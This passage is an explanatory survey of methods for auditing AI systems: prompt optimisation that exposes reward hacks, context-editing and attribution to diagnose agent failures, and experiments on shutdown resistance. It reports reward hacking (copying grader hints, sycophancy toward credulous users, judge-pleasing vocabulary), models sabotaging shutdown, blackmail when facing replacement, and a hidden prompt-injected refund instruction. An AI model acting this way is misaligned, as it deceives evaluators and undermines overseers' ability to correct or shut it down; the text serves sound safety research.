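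The claim that everything learned must be in the prompt is almost true by construction. If a model hacks in 5% of rollouts with the old prompt and 80% with the new one, the new text must have caused the increase. But the prompt only has to contain what changes the model's behaviour, so it might not describe a hack the model already used.

The early version of Word Chain, described in the first section, had this problem. The researchers fixed it by replacing a request for "a ruthlessly critical eye" with one for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The executor then had to give up an honest habit to gain reward, so the optimiser had to write an instruction telling it to do so. The researchers advise starting with a model that doesn't already hack, but this could be difficult in real environments, since most current models have been through reinforcement learning on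 many other rewards and may have learned hacks from it.

An optimiser can also change an agent's behaviour by deleting instructions from its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an incident in which corrupted labels led the optimiser to remove correct compliance rules. Someone who read only the final prompt would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was the missing rules. An auditor therefore has to compare the optimised prompt with the original, line by line.

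### When the reflector cannot see the pattern

A model-written prompt can only describe a strategy that the reflector has detected. In Biddulph and Carroll's environments, the evidence was easy to see, because a reply that endorses a conspiracy theory looks different from one that rejects it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tests optimisers on data whose pattern a reader cannot see.

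Hu and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. For example, a teacher model with a system prompt to love cats continues thousands of number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats, although cats never appear in the data. Hu and colleagues asked whether an optimiser could recover the teacher's prompt from the numbers.

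In theory, it can. Let $s^{*}$ be the teacher's prompt and $s$ a candidate. The optimiser looks for the $s$ with the lowest loss, which is low when the model finds the teacher's answers likely. For unlimited data, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = C + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^{*}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a request to continue a sequence, $p(\cdot \mid x, s)$ gives the probability of each possible answer under prompt $s$, and $C$ does not depend on $s$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the teacher continues a sequence with 3 or 7, each half the time, and the probabilities under a candidate prompt are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) \approx 0.51$. It is never negative and is zero only when the probabilities match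 exactly, so no prompt can have a lower loss than the teacher's own. Hu and colleagues extend the result of Nikolaou and colleagues from the previous section to show that, under mild conditions, no other prompt has an equally low loss. Real datasets are finite, and researchers filter them, so the theorem gives a reason to try the search but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

The practical results depended heavily on the optimiser. Hu and colleagues ran each method 20 times in total with Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, on data from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The table shows the average loss on held-out data, how often the model picked the teacher's animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt, and how many recovered prompts named that animal.

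| Prompt | Loss | Picked the animal | Named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | |
| From OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| From GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| From LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| From SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

OPRO, which also has a language model write its prompts, is the closest of these methods to GEPA. With GPT-5.4-mini as the proposer, it wrote a prompt for the cat data that begins "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver". The prompt is a readable, sensible description of the task but useless for finding the trait. OPRO's prompts also fitted the data worse than no prompt. GCG searches token by token with gradients, much as AutoPrompt does. It found strings with a lower loss, but they were gibberish and barely changed the model's preference.

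SALVE, the method Hu and colleagues developed, begins with a soft prompt of 128 vectors, trained on the data by gradient descent. It then puts the soft prompt where the system prompt would go and asks the same model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model often answers with something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round the model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE scores the 64 results by their loss on 256 training examples and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds, it returns the partial or complete prompt with the lowest loss. The one for the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". (LARGO also has the model put a soft prompt into words, but without this search.)

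These experiments show that a readable prompt can miss what the data teaches even when a short English sentence would capture it. They do not contradict Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, because the target was a dataset rather than a reward and Hu and colleagues did not test GEPA. Using SALVE instead requires the model's weights and a loss that can train a soft prompt.

SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had not passed them on to a student. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the student, for example by adjusting only its embeddings, some of the traits did appear. A recovered prompt therefore shows what the data could teach, which may be more than a student learns in a particular training run. The same is probably true of rewards. If GEPA finds a hack, the reward function does reward it, but reinforcement learning may not find the same one.

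### Removing the hack from the prompt

Once a reader has found the instructions that describe a hack, they can easily delete them, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitisation. They used a language model for this, but each search returns only one prompt, so a person could do it with care. The proxy reward is the flawed score that GEPA had raised, and the true reward measures what the designer wanted. After sanitisation, the proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the model hacked less often.

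A made-up example based on Hinted MMLU shows how both scores can move. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have a wrong hint, and the model answers 70% correctly when it ignores hints. GEPA adds sound advice that would raise this to 80%, but also an instruction to copy any hint. The model now gets 40 of the questions without hints right and copies all 50 hints, so its proxy score is 90 and its true score is 40. Deleting the instruction about hints lowers the proxy score to about 40 and raises the true score to 80.

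The rise in the true score does not by itself show that the sound advice survived sanitisation. If sanitisation had deleted that advice too, the score would still have risen from 40 to 70, which is what the original prompt scored. It is more useful to compare the sanitised prompt with the original. Biddulph and Carroll report that sanitisation preserves legitimate gains.

In the sycophancy example, sanitising the shortened prompt leaves only a few lines, which instruct the model to reply that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology, neuroscience, stress or fatigue, and make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy. (Biddulph and Carroll combined shortening and sanitisation only as an illustration, not in their experiments.) Sanitising deletes the reward hack, so the model no longer sorts users by credulity. But the remaining advice suits an environment where users bring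 mistaken or speculative beliefs, and it could still do harm outside the tasks that produced it. A real user who had found a tracking device in their car might get the same speech about stress.

Sanitisation sometimes left remnants that continued to cause hacking. Biddulph and Carroll give three kinds:

- An example of the behaviour can induce it without any explanation.
- In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake Python script that seemed to grade the model against a particular answer. A line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy that answer more often.
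- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

In these cases the model still hacked less than it had with the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful person could spot such lines because they look odd. That seems right for the jargon, but the grading-script line could easily pass as a harmless description of the job. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate on a judge's check of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. That change could have looked just as harmless, because most reviewers would approve an instruction to use standard terms.

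Rerunning the model after sanitisation and measuring the hack again is more reliable than rereading the prompt. If the hack rate is still above its original level, the auditor can remove the suspicious lines one at a time. This check only works for hacks the auditor already knows about. The auditor could only detect the remnant of an unnoticed hack through a gap between the reward and some independent measure of quality.

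### Learning from a model trained by reinforcement learning

On Agrawal and colleagues' benchmarks, GEPA mostly did better than reinforcement learning. But in two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no optimised prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning obtained. They suggest that GEPA's few large rewrites may find less than many small changes to the weights, and that some strategies may be hard to put into words. GEPA can also make a prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started it from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

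An auditor can find one hack using an optimised prompt that earns less reward than reinforcement learning, but the shortfall could mean that the search has missed others. Suppose the starting prompt earns 0.40, reinforcement learning reaches 0.90 and GEPA reaches 0.75. GEPA has matched 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The rest could come from the trained model carrying out the same strategy more skilfully, or from a second exploit that the prompt doesn't mention. Even equal rewards would not prove that the prompted and trained models use the same strategy.

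Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by using a trained model as a teacher. They trained a model on the flawed reward with reinforcement learning, then showed GEPA examples of that model's behaviour on the same tasks. The reflector could then work from successful hacks that its own executor might never have found. The teacher improved GEPA's performance even when the reflector could not see the teacher's chain of thought, so the method might work on models whose reasoning is absent or unreadable. Biddulph and Carroll suggest training the teacher to explain what it has learned, using reinforcement learning to improve the reflector, and optimising whole scaffolds.

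Ordinary GEPA explores a reward, whereas GEPA with a teacher starts to describe what a particular trained model does. That description is much more relevant to a developer who already has such a model and wants to know what it learned. The developer still has to check the description against the model, ideally on new tasks where the description implies surprising behaviour. For example, if the teacher agrees only with trusting users according to the prompt, the developer could give the teacher the same question twice and change only the notes about the user.

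Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest where this could fail. Their optimisers also had to infer a teacher's trait from its outputs, and the one that used a language model to propose prompts never succeeded. SALVE did much better when the trait came from a prompt, but it was less reliable when the trait came from steering the teacher's activations. Reinforcement learning does not begin with a prompt either, so some of what it teaches may have no short description in English.

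Readers of Biddulph and Carroll's work have proposed two ways to investigate what a single prompt misses. One is to repeat the search with different random seeds and compare the resulting prompts. If each search had a 60% chance of finding a particular hack, the chance that five independent searches would all miss it is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. With a 10% chance per search, all five would miss it 59% of the time. OPRO's twenty failures suggest that searches with the same reflector tend to miss the same hacks, so it would be sensible to vary the reflector as well as the seed.

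The second proposal is to examine the difference between the trained model and the original model with its optimised prompt. Researchers could run both on the same tasks, subtract their average activations, and use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are stronger in the trained model. They could also train a small LoRA (the extra weights described earlier) to make the prompted model behave like the trained one, then analyse those weights. If either method pointed to flattery, for example, they could add a sentence about it to the prompt and continue optimising with GEPA. Feature labels are less precise than a sentence in a prompt, and these are still ideas for experiments, so it is unclear how much they would reveal.

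### Using the prompt to repair the reward

Biddulph and Carroll suggest deploying a sanitised prompt in place of a model trained on the flawed reward. The developer would know more about what the system had learned, though in two of the three environments even the unsanitised prompts earned less reward than training did. They also suggest using the prompt to fix the reward before anyone trains on it. If a Hinted MMLU prompt mentions hints, the designer could remove accidental hints from the training data. If a Word Chain prompt discourages self-criticism, the designer could hide the commentary from the judge.

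This second use is less demanding, because the search is worthwhile even if it misses some exploits. Each exploit it finds can be tested directly, and fixing it helps every model later trained on that reward.

The designer would start with a version of the research agent that cites honestly and run GEPA against the judge that never opens the cited pages. Suppose the new prompt tells the agent to attach a citation to every sentence, whether or not the page supports it. The designer could then make a second version of the judge that does open the pages, and run the search several times with each version from the same starting prompt. If the instruction appeared in most searches with the old judge and in none with the new one, that would be strong evidence that the old reward had favoured it. If it still appeared with the new judge, the designer would need to check that judge too.

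## How can editing the context show why an agent failed?

A designer who suspects that a reward is at fault can change it and rerun the search. When an agent has failed, the designer can run a similar but smaller test by changing one part of the agent's context, rerunning the agent many times and checking whether it fails less often.

Having a language model read the record of the run and explain the failure, as GEPA's reflector does, is much quicker than editing the context. In *TRACE* (2026), a model works backwards from the final answer through the tool outputs and the agent's reasoning, looking for the earliest point that conflicts with what the user wanted. The model relies mainly on the written reasoning, where the agent often names the document it is following.

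This kind of diagnosis is a hypothesis until someone tests it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results for GPT-4o on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-4o found the decisive step in at most 17% of cases, compared with 19% for random guessing. On the other part, it found the step in at most 9%, compared with 4% for guessing. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer ones probably do better, but a fluent account of a failure is still easy to produce and hard to check by reading.

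### A debugging procedure

The designer could investigate the research agent's bad citations as follows:

1. Collect failures. The designer decides what counts as one (here, any report with at least one unsupported citation) and checks by opening the cited pages. The scaffold saves the full context and every tool result, so that it can restart a run from any step.
2. Form a hypothesis from the traces. In many of the bad runs, the agent cited a page that it had seen only as a snippet in the search results. The system prompt contains the line "Support every sentence with a citation", which may push the agent to cite whatever it has. A version history might also show that the trouble began when someone added this line.
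3. Change one part of the context. The designer deletes that line and leaves everything else alone.
4. Rerun the agent many times on the same questions, with and without the line.
5. Compare the two failure rates.
6. Repeat the comparison on new questions.

In step 4, the designer reruns the original prompt as well as the edited one because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any edit. Suppose the agent fails 30% of the time on every question. Out of 100 questions, it will fail about 30. If the designer makes a useless edit and reruns those 30, only about nine will fail again, and the edit will seem to have fixed the other 21. Rerunning the original prompt on the same 30 questions would show about the same improvement.

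Even a real improvement may not confirm the diagnosis, as Melcer and colleagues' experiments with wrong training answers showed. The designer can guard against this by also testing a placebo edit, such as swapping a different line of similar length. Deleting the suspected cause is also a more direct test than adding an instruction. If the agent improves after the designer adds "open each page before citing it", the new line helped, but it might have helped whatever caused the bad citations.

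The new questions in step 6 serve as a held-out test and as a way to check for side effects, such as reports that now contain too few citations.

### How many reruns are enough?

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the record of an agent's run to the execution trace that programmers inspect when debugging ordinary software. An agent's failures are harder to reproduce, however, because an agent may fail on one run and succeed on the next with exactly the same context, whereas ordinary software usually fails the same way each time.

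To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the context needs roughly this many runs:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For failure rates of 80% and 70%, the numerator is $7.84 \times 0.37 \approx 2.9$, and dividing by $0.1^2$ gives about 290 runs per version. At two dollars a run, the comparison would cost almost $1,200. Detecting a fall from 80% to 40% would take only about 20 runs per version, but detecting a fall to 78% would take about 6,500, so testing small effects one at a time is rarely worthwhile.

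The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Ten reruns on each of 29 questions make 290 runs, but they mostly show what happens on those questions.

Some automated debuggers use far fewer runs. *DoVer* (2025) turns each suspected cause into an edit, replays the run once with that edit, and checks whether the agent succeeds or at least gets further. But if the unedited agent would succeed on 30% of reruns anyway, a success in that one replay is only about three times as likely with a perfect fix as with an edit that does nothing.

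*CausalFlow* (2026) also edits single steps, reruns everything after them, and keeps the smallest edits that turn a failure into a success. It repaired a substantial fraction of failed runs on four benchmarks. These repairs help the agent finish its task, but they do not show that the edited step caused the failure, because a good decision late in a run can make up for an earlier mistake.

### Finding the step that mattered

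The step where a failure becomes visible is often not the step that caused it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The tool call that issues the refund only carries out the decision the agent made in the step before.

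Shah's software reruns an agent from any step. It can make the agent choose again from the same context (resampling), force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier history, or switch to a different model. Resampling changes only the random choice, so it shows how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to do at that step.

Resampling a step is hard to interpret because the agent also has to make every later choice again. Suppose a research agent either opens a page or relies on the snippet at step 3, then writes a sentence at step 4, and the citation is bad whenever it relied on the snippet. It relies on the snippet 40% of the time. If we resample step 3 of a failed run, the failure rate falls from 100% to 40%. Resampling step 1 has the same effect, because the agent then makes the step 3 choice again, while resampling only step 4 leaves the rate at 100%.

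Shah's rule is to choose the latest step that still has a clear effect. Here that is step 3, the last point at which a different choice could have saved the run. But the chosen step can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent notices and removes a bad citation 5% of the time while writing, twenty reruns from step 4 would probably show no clear effect, but several hundred would, and step 4 would then be the one to choose. The size of each effect is therefore worth reporting along with the chosen step.

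So far, Shah has validated the method only on small simulations with known causes. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because rerunning a real refund would pay the customer again.

### When deleting one part is misleading

A reader can easily misjudge which parts of a prompt matter. In one prompt from GEPA, nearly half the words were memorised answers that earned no reward, as Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. The obvious check is to delete each part in turn and measure what changes. If $N$ is the full set of parts and $v(S)$ is the failure rate when the context contains only the parts in $S$, the leave-one-out effect of part $i$ is

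$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This works well when each part acts separately. But suppose the research agent's prompt contains instruction A, "Support every sentence with a citation", and instruction B, "Never leave a sentence without a source", and the failure rates are as follows:

| Instructions in the prompt | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 80% |
| B only | 78% |
| A only | 79% |
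| Neither | 10% |

Instructions A and B together account for 70 of the 80 points, but the leave-one-out effect is only 2 points for A and 1 point for B. Either instruction is enough to cause the problem, so deleting just one has little effect. A designer who deleted them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake. They consider every order in which one could add the parts to the context, and average how much each part raises the failure rate when its turn comes:

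$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(B_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, and $B_\pi(i)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in that order. A raises the failure rate by 69 points (from 10% to 79%) when it comes first and by 2 points (from 78% to 80%) when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35.5 points. B adds 68 points when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is 34.5. The two values add up to 70 points, the full difference between having both instructions and neither.

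Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Shah simulated a run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The reported results imply that each step went wrong 30% of the time when resampled. If we keep one mistake and resample only the other step, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, so each step seems responsible for 70 percentage points. Together that makes 140 points, but resampling both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 9%. The exact Shapley values are 45.5 points each, and Shah's estimates were 44 and 45.

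A Shapley value does not predict the effect of an edit. Deleting A alone would lower the failure rate by 2 points, although A's Shapley value is 35.5. To fix the agent, the designer has to delete both instructions, and the four failure rates show this more clearly than the Shapley values do. Testing every combination is therefore best when there are two or three suspected causes. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing each 290 times would take almost 300,000 runs. Shah instead estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders, within a fixed budget.

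### Estimating many effects at once

A research agent may read hundreds of sentences before it writes one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, showed how to estimate the effect of each sentence without deleting them one by one. Their method keeps or drops each sentence at random, with equal probability, and computes how likely the model is to give its original response in the reduced context. It repeats this with other random selections, then fits a simple formula to the results:

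$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

In this formula, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 random selections were enough to identify the two that mattered. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 deletions.

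Random selection also helps with redundant instructions. A quarter of the selections leave out both A and B, so the method can detect their joint effect. If applied directly to failure rates, it would give A an average effect of 35.5 points, the same as its Shapley value, though the two measures can differ when there are more than two parts. But the formula only adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent that either instruction alone is enough.

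Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 selections, it matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less computation. When they hid malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite distinguishes a source that supports a statement from a source that led the model to make it. Ordinary citations are supposed to show support, whereas ContextCite is used to find the cause. If the research agent misreads a page and writes something false, the page caused the claim but does not support it. An agent may also cite a page that supports a claim it took from somewhere else.

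ContextCite measures how likely the model would be to repeat an existing response word for word, without having it write a new one. Deleting a sentence from the context might make that wording much less likely even if the agent would still make the same bad citation in other words. The designer can therefore use the scores to help choose which part of the context to edit, but still needs full reruns to find out whether the edit lowers the failure rate. The method also requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

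### Tracing an agent's actions

Later methods take account of the order in which an agent reads things. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give a model the record of a run one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the probability of the final action $a$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1})$$

$C_{\le i}$ is everything up to and including step $i$. A large $g_i$ means the action became much more likely once the model read that step. The calculation takes only one pass per step, but it is biased towards whichever cause comes first. If the percentages for A and B were probabilities of a single action and A came first, A would score $\ln(0.79/0.10) \approx 2.07$ and B only $\ln(0.80/0.79) \approx 0.01$. Putting B first would reverse the result.

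Qian and colleagues rank individual sentences within the highest-scoring steps by adding two numbers. The first is how much the action's probability falls without the sentence, as in leave-one-out. The second compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given the whole context. The second number helps with redundant causes, because a sentence that is enough by itself to make the action likely scores well even if deleting it changes little.

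In one case, a family finance assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. The user had bought the laptop despite the assistant's advice to look for something cheaper, and the assistant then generalised from that one purchase to the chair. The diagnosis is plausible and easy to test by removing the message, rerunning the conversation many times and counting how often the assistant still recommends the chair.

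The evidence for the method is limited. Qian and colleagues constructed eight runs and asked five people to mark the sentences that most likely drove the agent's action, keeping only the sentences that all five marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These scores are consistent with 16 test cases, in which case the method would have matched the readers in only two more cases than the others did. The test also measures agreement with careful readers, who could be wrong about what drove the model's action.

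*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with more than 1,300 annotated runs that include normal actions, unsafe actions and refusals. Each run has exactly one primary cause, and some also have a chain of contributing steps. Chen and colleagues chose a single cause because annotators would find it harder to agree on a set of equal ones, so the benchmark can't properly represent a case like A and B, where either cause alone is enough.

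Different parts of an action can also have different causes. Liu and colleagues describe an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message explains which booking number it used. Their method therefore takes a question along with the action. It has a small open model choose between the real action and an alternative without the feature the question is about, then uses gradients to find which words in the history most affect that choice, favouring words related to the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the paper's tests, ContextCite took 64 forward passes and leave-one-out took about 41.

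Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,041 questions about agents that run on GPT-4.1. With Granite 3.3 2B as the small model, it ranked the correct source first 57% of the time, compared with 38% for ContextCite and 32% for leave-one-out. With Qwen3.5 2B, leave-one-out was more accurate than the new method, at 45% against 38%. The older methods were not given the question, so the comparison favours the new one. A combination of three small models reached 64.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60.4% by reading the whole record.

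The small models' gradients show what affects their own choices, rather than those of the agent that took the action. In a separate test with open models, some small models identified the annotated source better than the acting model's own gradients did. This suggests that the benchmark mostly rewards finding the text a sensible reader would connect with the action. Liu and colleagues say that the traces do not establish what happened inside the acting model. Their method suits an audit, where someone needs to find the relevant policy or message quickly, but a designer who wants to know the cause still has to edit that text and rerun the agent.

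### Which edits tend to help?

Every prompt search produces a long series of edits, with a score before and after each one. Gong and Wen (2026) used these records in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* to study which kinds of edit are associated with better or worse results. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy with MIPROv2, and another 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA. The searches covered five models and 11 benchmarks, with the benchmarks sorted into five groups of tasks.

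The edits were described in three ways. GPT-4o scored each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity and redundant information. One program measured simpler properties, such as the number of words and examples, and another searched the inserted text for phrases such as "step by step", "make sure to" or "briefly".

A raw comparison would be unfair because optimisers do not choose their edits at random. Suppose an optimiser adds reminders to 80% of long prompts and only 20% of short ones. Prompts with new reminders would then be mostly long, and their results might reflect their length. Gong and Wen therefore gave more weight to unusual cases. Before rescaling, a long prompt without a new reminder would count as $1/0.2 = 5$ cases, and a long prompt with one would count as $1/0.8 = 1.25$. This weighting gives both groups a similar mix of lengths. They used this method to adjust for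 several features of the earlier prompt, along with the model, the dataset and the stage of the search.

Four associations survived a correction for the large number of comparisons:

| Edit | Tasks | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential reasoning, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| Adds prompts for the model to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
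| Inserts reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Inserts requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

The last result makes sense if a request for brevity stops the model from working through the problem. The mathematics result is the largest, but it depends heavily on one dataset. Before adjustment, reminders were associated with a fall of 27.7 points on MultiArith, based on 64 edits, but only 1.9 points on GSM8K, based on 14. The models also started at about 97% accuracy in mathematics, so an edit could lower accuracy much more than raise it.

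The finding about redundant information is also less certain than it seems. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough measure of redundancy, but in sequential reasoning a higher word count went with a rise of 9.7 points, the opposite of the result for redundancy. Extra words may not be the same as redundant words, but in that case the word counts do not support the finding.

Gong and Wen say their study is observational. They could not adjust for everything in the history of each search, and an optimiser may add reminders because earlier prompts have failed, so the reminders may be a result of poor performance rather than its cause. Optimisers also change several things at once. Reminders and step-by-step instructions appeared together in 24% of the pairs. The results can help researchers choose which edits to test first. To find out whether "make sure to" lowers mathematics scores, researchers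 would need to insert it into a random half of a large set of prompts and compare the scores.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Editing the context can also test claims about a model's motives. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. This may reflect a drive for self-preservation, or the models may have had two conflicting instructions and prioritised the maths.

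Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested these explanations in a similar environment. They began by reading the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often said that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. They then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Complied with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
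| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the maths is finished | 100% |

In the first four versions, Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. They also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and both models complied every time.

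The last two rows of the table are the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should resist most when it faces replacement and should still resist after finishing its work. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs of each version, so its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3% in both.

The increase from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because the new instructions changed two things. They gave the shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems, since it had sometimes stopped altogether, believing this was how to comply. Some of the improvement could have come from the second change. Testing each change separately would have shown whether it did.

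The wording evidently matters a lot. In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance but didn't end it. The strongest instruction told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the ones they wrote themselves. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. It also links the resistance to unfinished tasks.

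One objection from readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article was that the instruction to allow the shutdown was never very ambiguous. Someone told to take a maths quiz but to let a visitor take their pen would not normally hide the pen. The reply was that the scene is more like an escape room, where a sudden warning might be part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning gives some support to this reply. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

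A more fundamental objection was that the clearer instruction may only have outweighed the model's reason for resisting shutdown. A system with almost any goal has such a reason, because it can't finish its task after being switched off. On this view, the model resisted for that reason, and the same reasoning could lead to other harmful actions that no instruction mentions. One of the researchers replied that a goal the model takes from its prompt is much less worrying than one it has in every situation, because a developer can limit the first kind with further instructions. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect a clear enough instruction to stop the resistance in this case.

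Another reader pointed to an experiment by Anthropic in which most models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement was their only conflict with the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result therefore may not carry over to other environments, and they do not claim that it does. They conclude that Palisade's environment is a poor place to look for a survival drive, because small changes in the instructions have such large effects.

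One reader suggested repeating the test with a goal that comes from fine-tuning instead of the prompt. In reply, the researchers predicted stronger resistance. Such a test would also be harder to interpret, because an experimenter couldn't delete the goal by editing the prompt and could only add instructions against it.

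## Can a search over inputs find what triggers a behaviour?

Editing the context helps explain a failure that has already happened. But sometimes a designer has a behaviour in mind and doesn't know what text would trigger it. For example, the designer of the research agent might want to know whether anything a user could type would make it invent a source. An optimiser can search for such text if the designer replaces the task score with a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of a particular output or the strength of a feature inside the model.

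### Weighing the target against fluency

A search that rewards only the target usually returns gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a term for natural text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, $f(t)$ is the target, and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability a language model gives to each token given the tokens before it. The average logarithm of these probabilities measures fluency, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. The negative of this average is called cross-entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. Short extracts from a large collection of ordinary writing had an average cross-entropy of 3.7.

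In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open research model, predict the word "dog" next. They banned prompts that contained "dog", because the search otherwise often repeated the word. The target was the gap between the logit of "dog" and that of its nearest rival. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. A gap of 3.24 makes "dog" about 26 times as likely as the rival. The table shows three of the prompts they found, with $L_\lambda$ calculated for three weights.

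| Prompt | Logit gap | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 4.28 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −87.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −103.5 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 8.81 | 3.7 | −4.2 | −171.7 |

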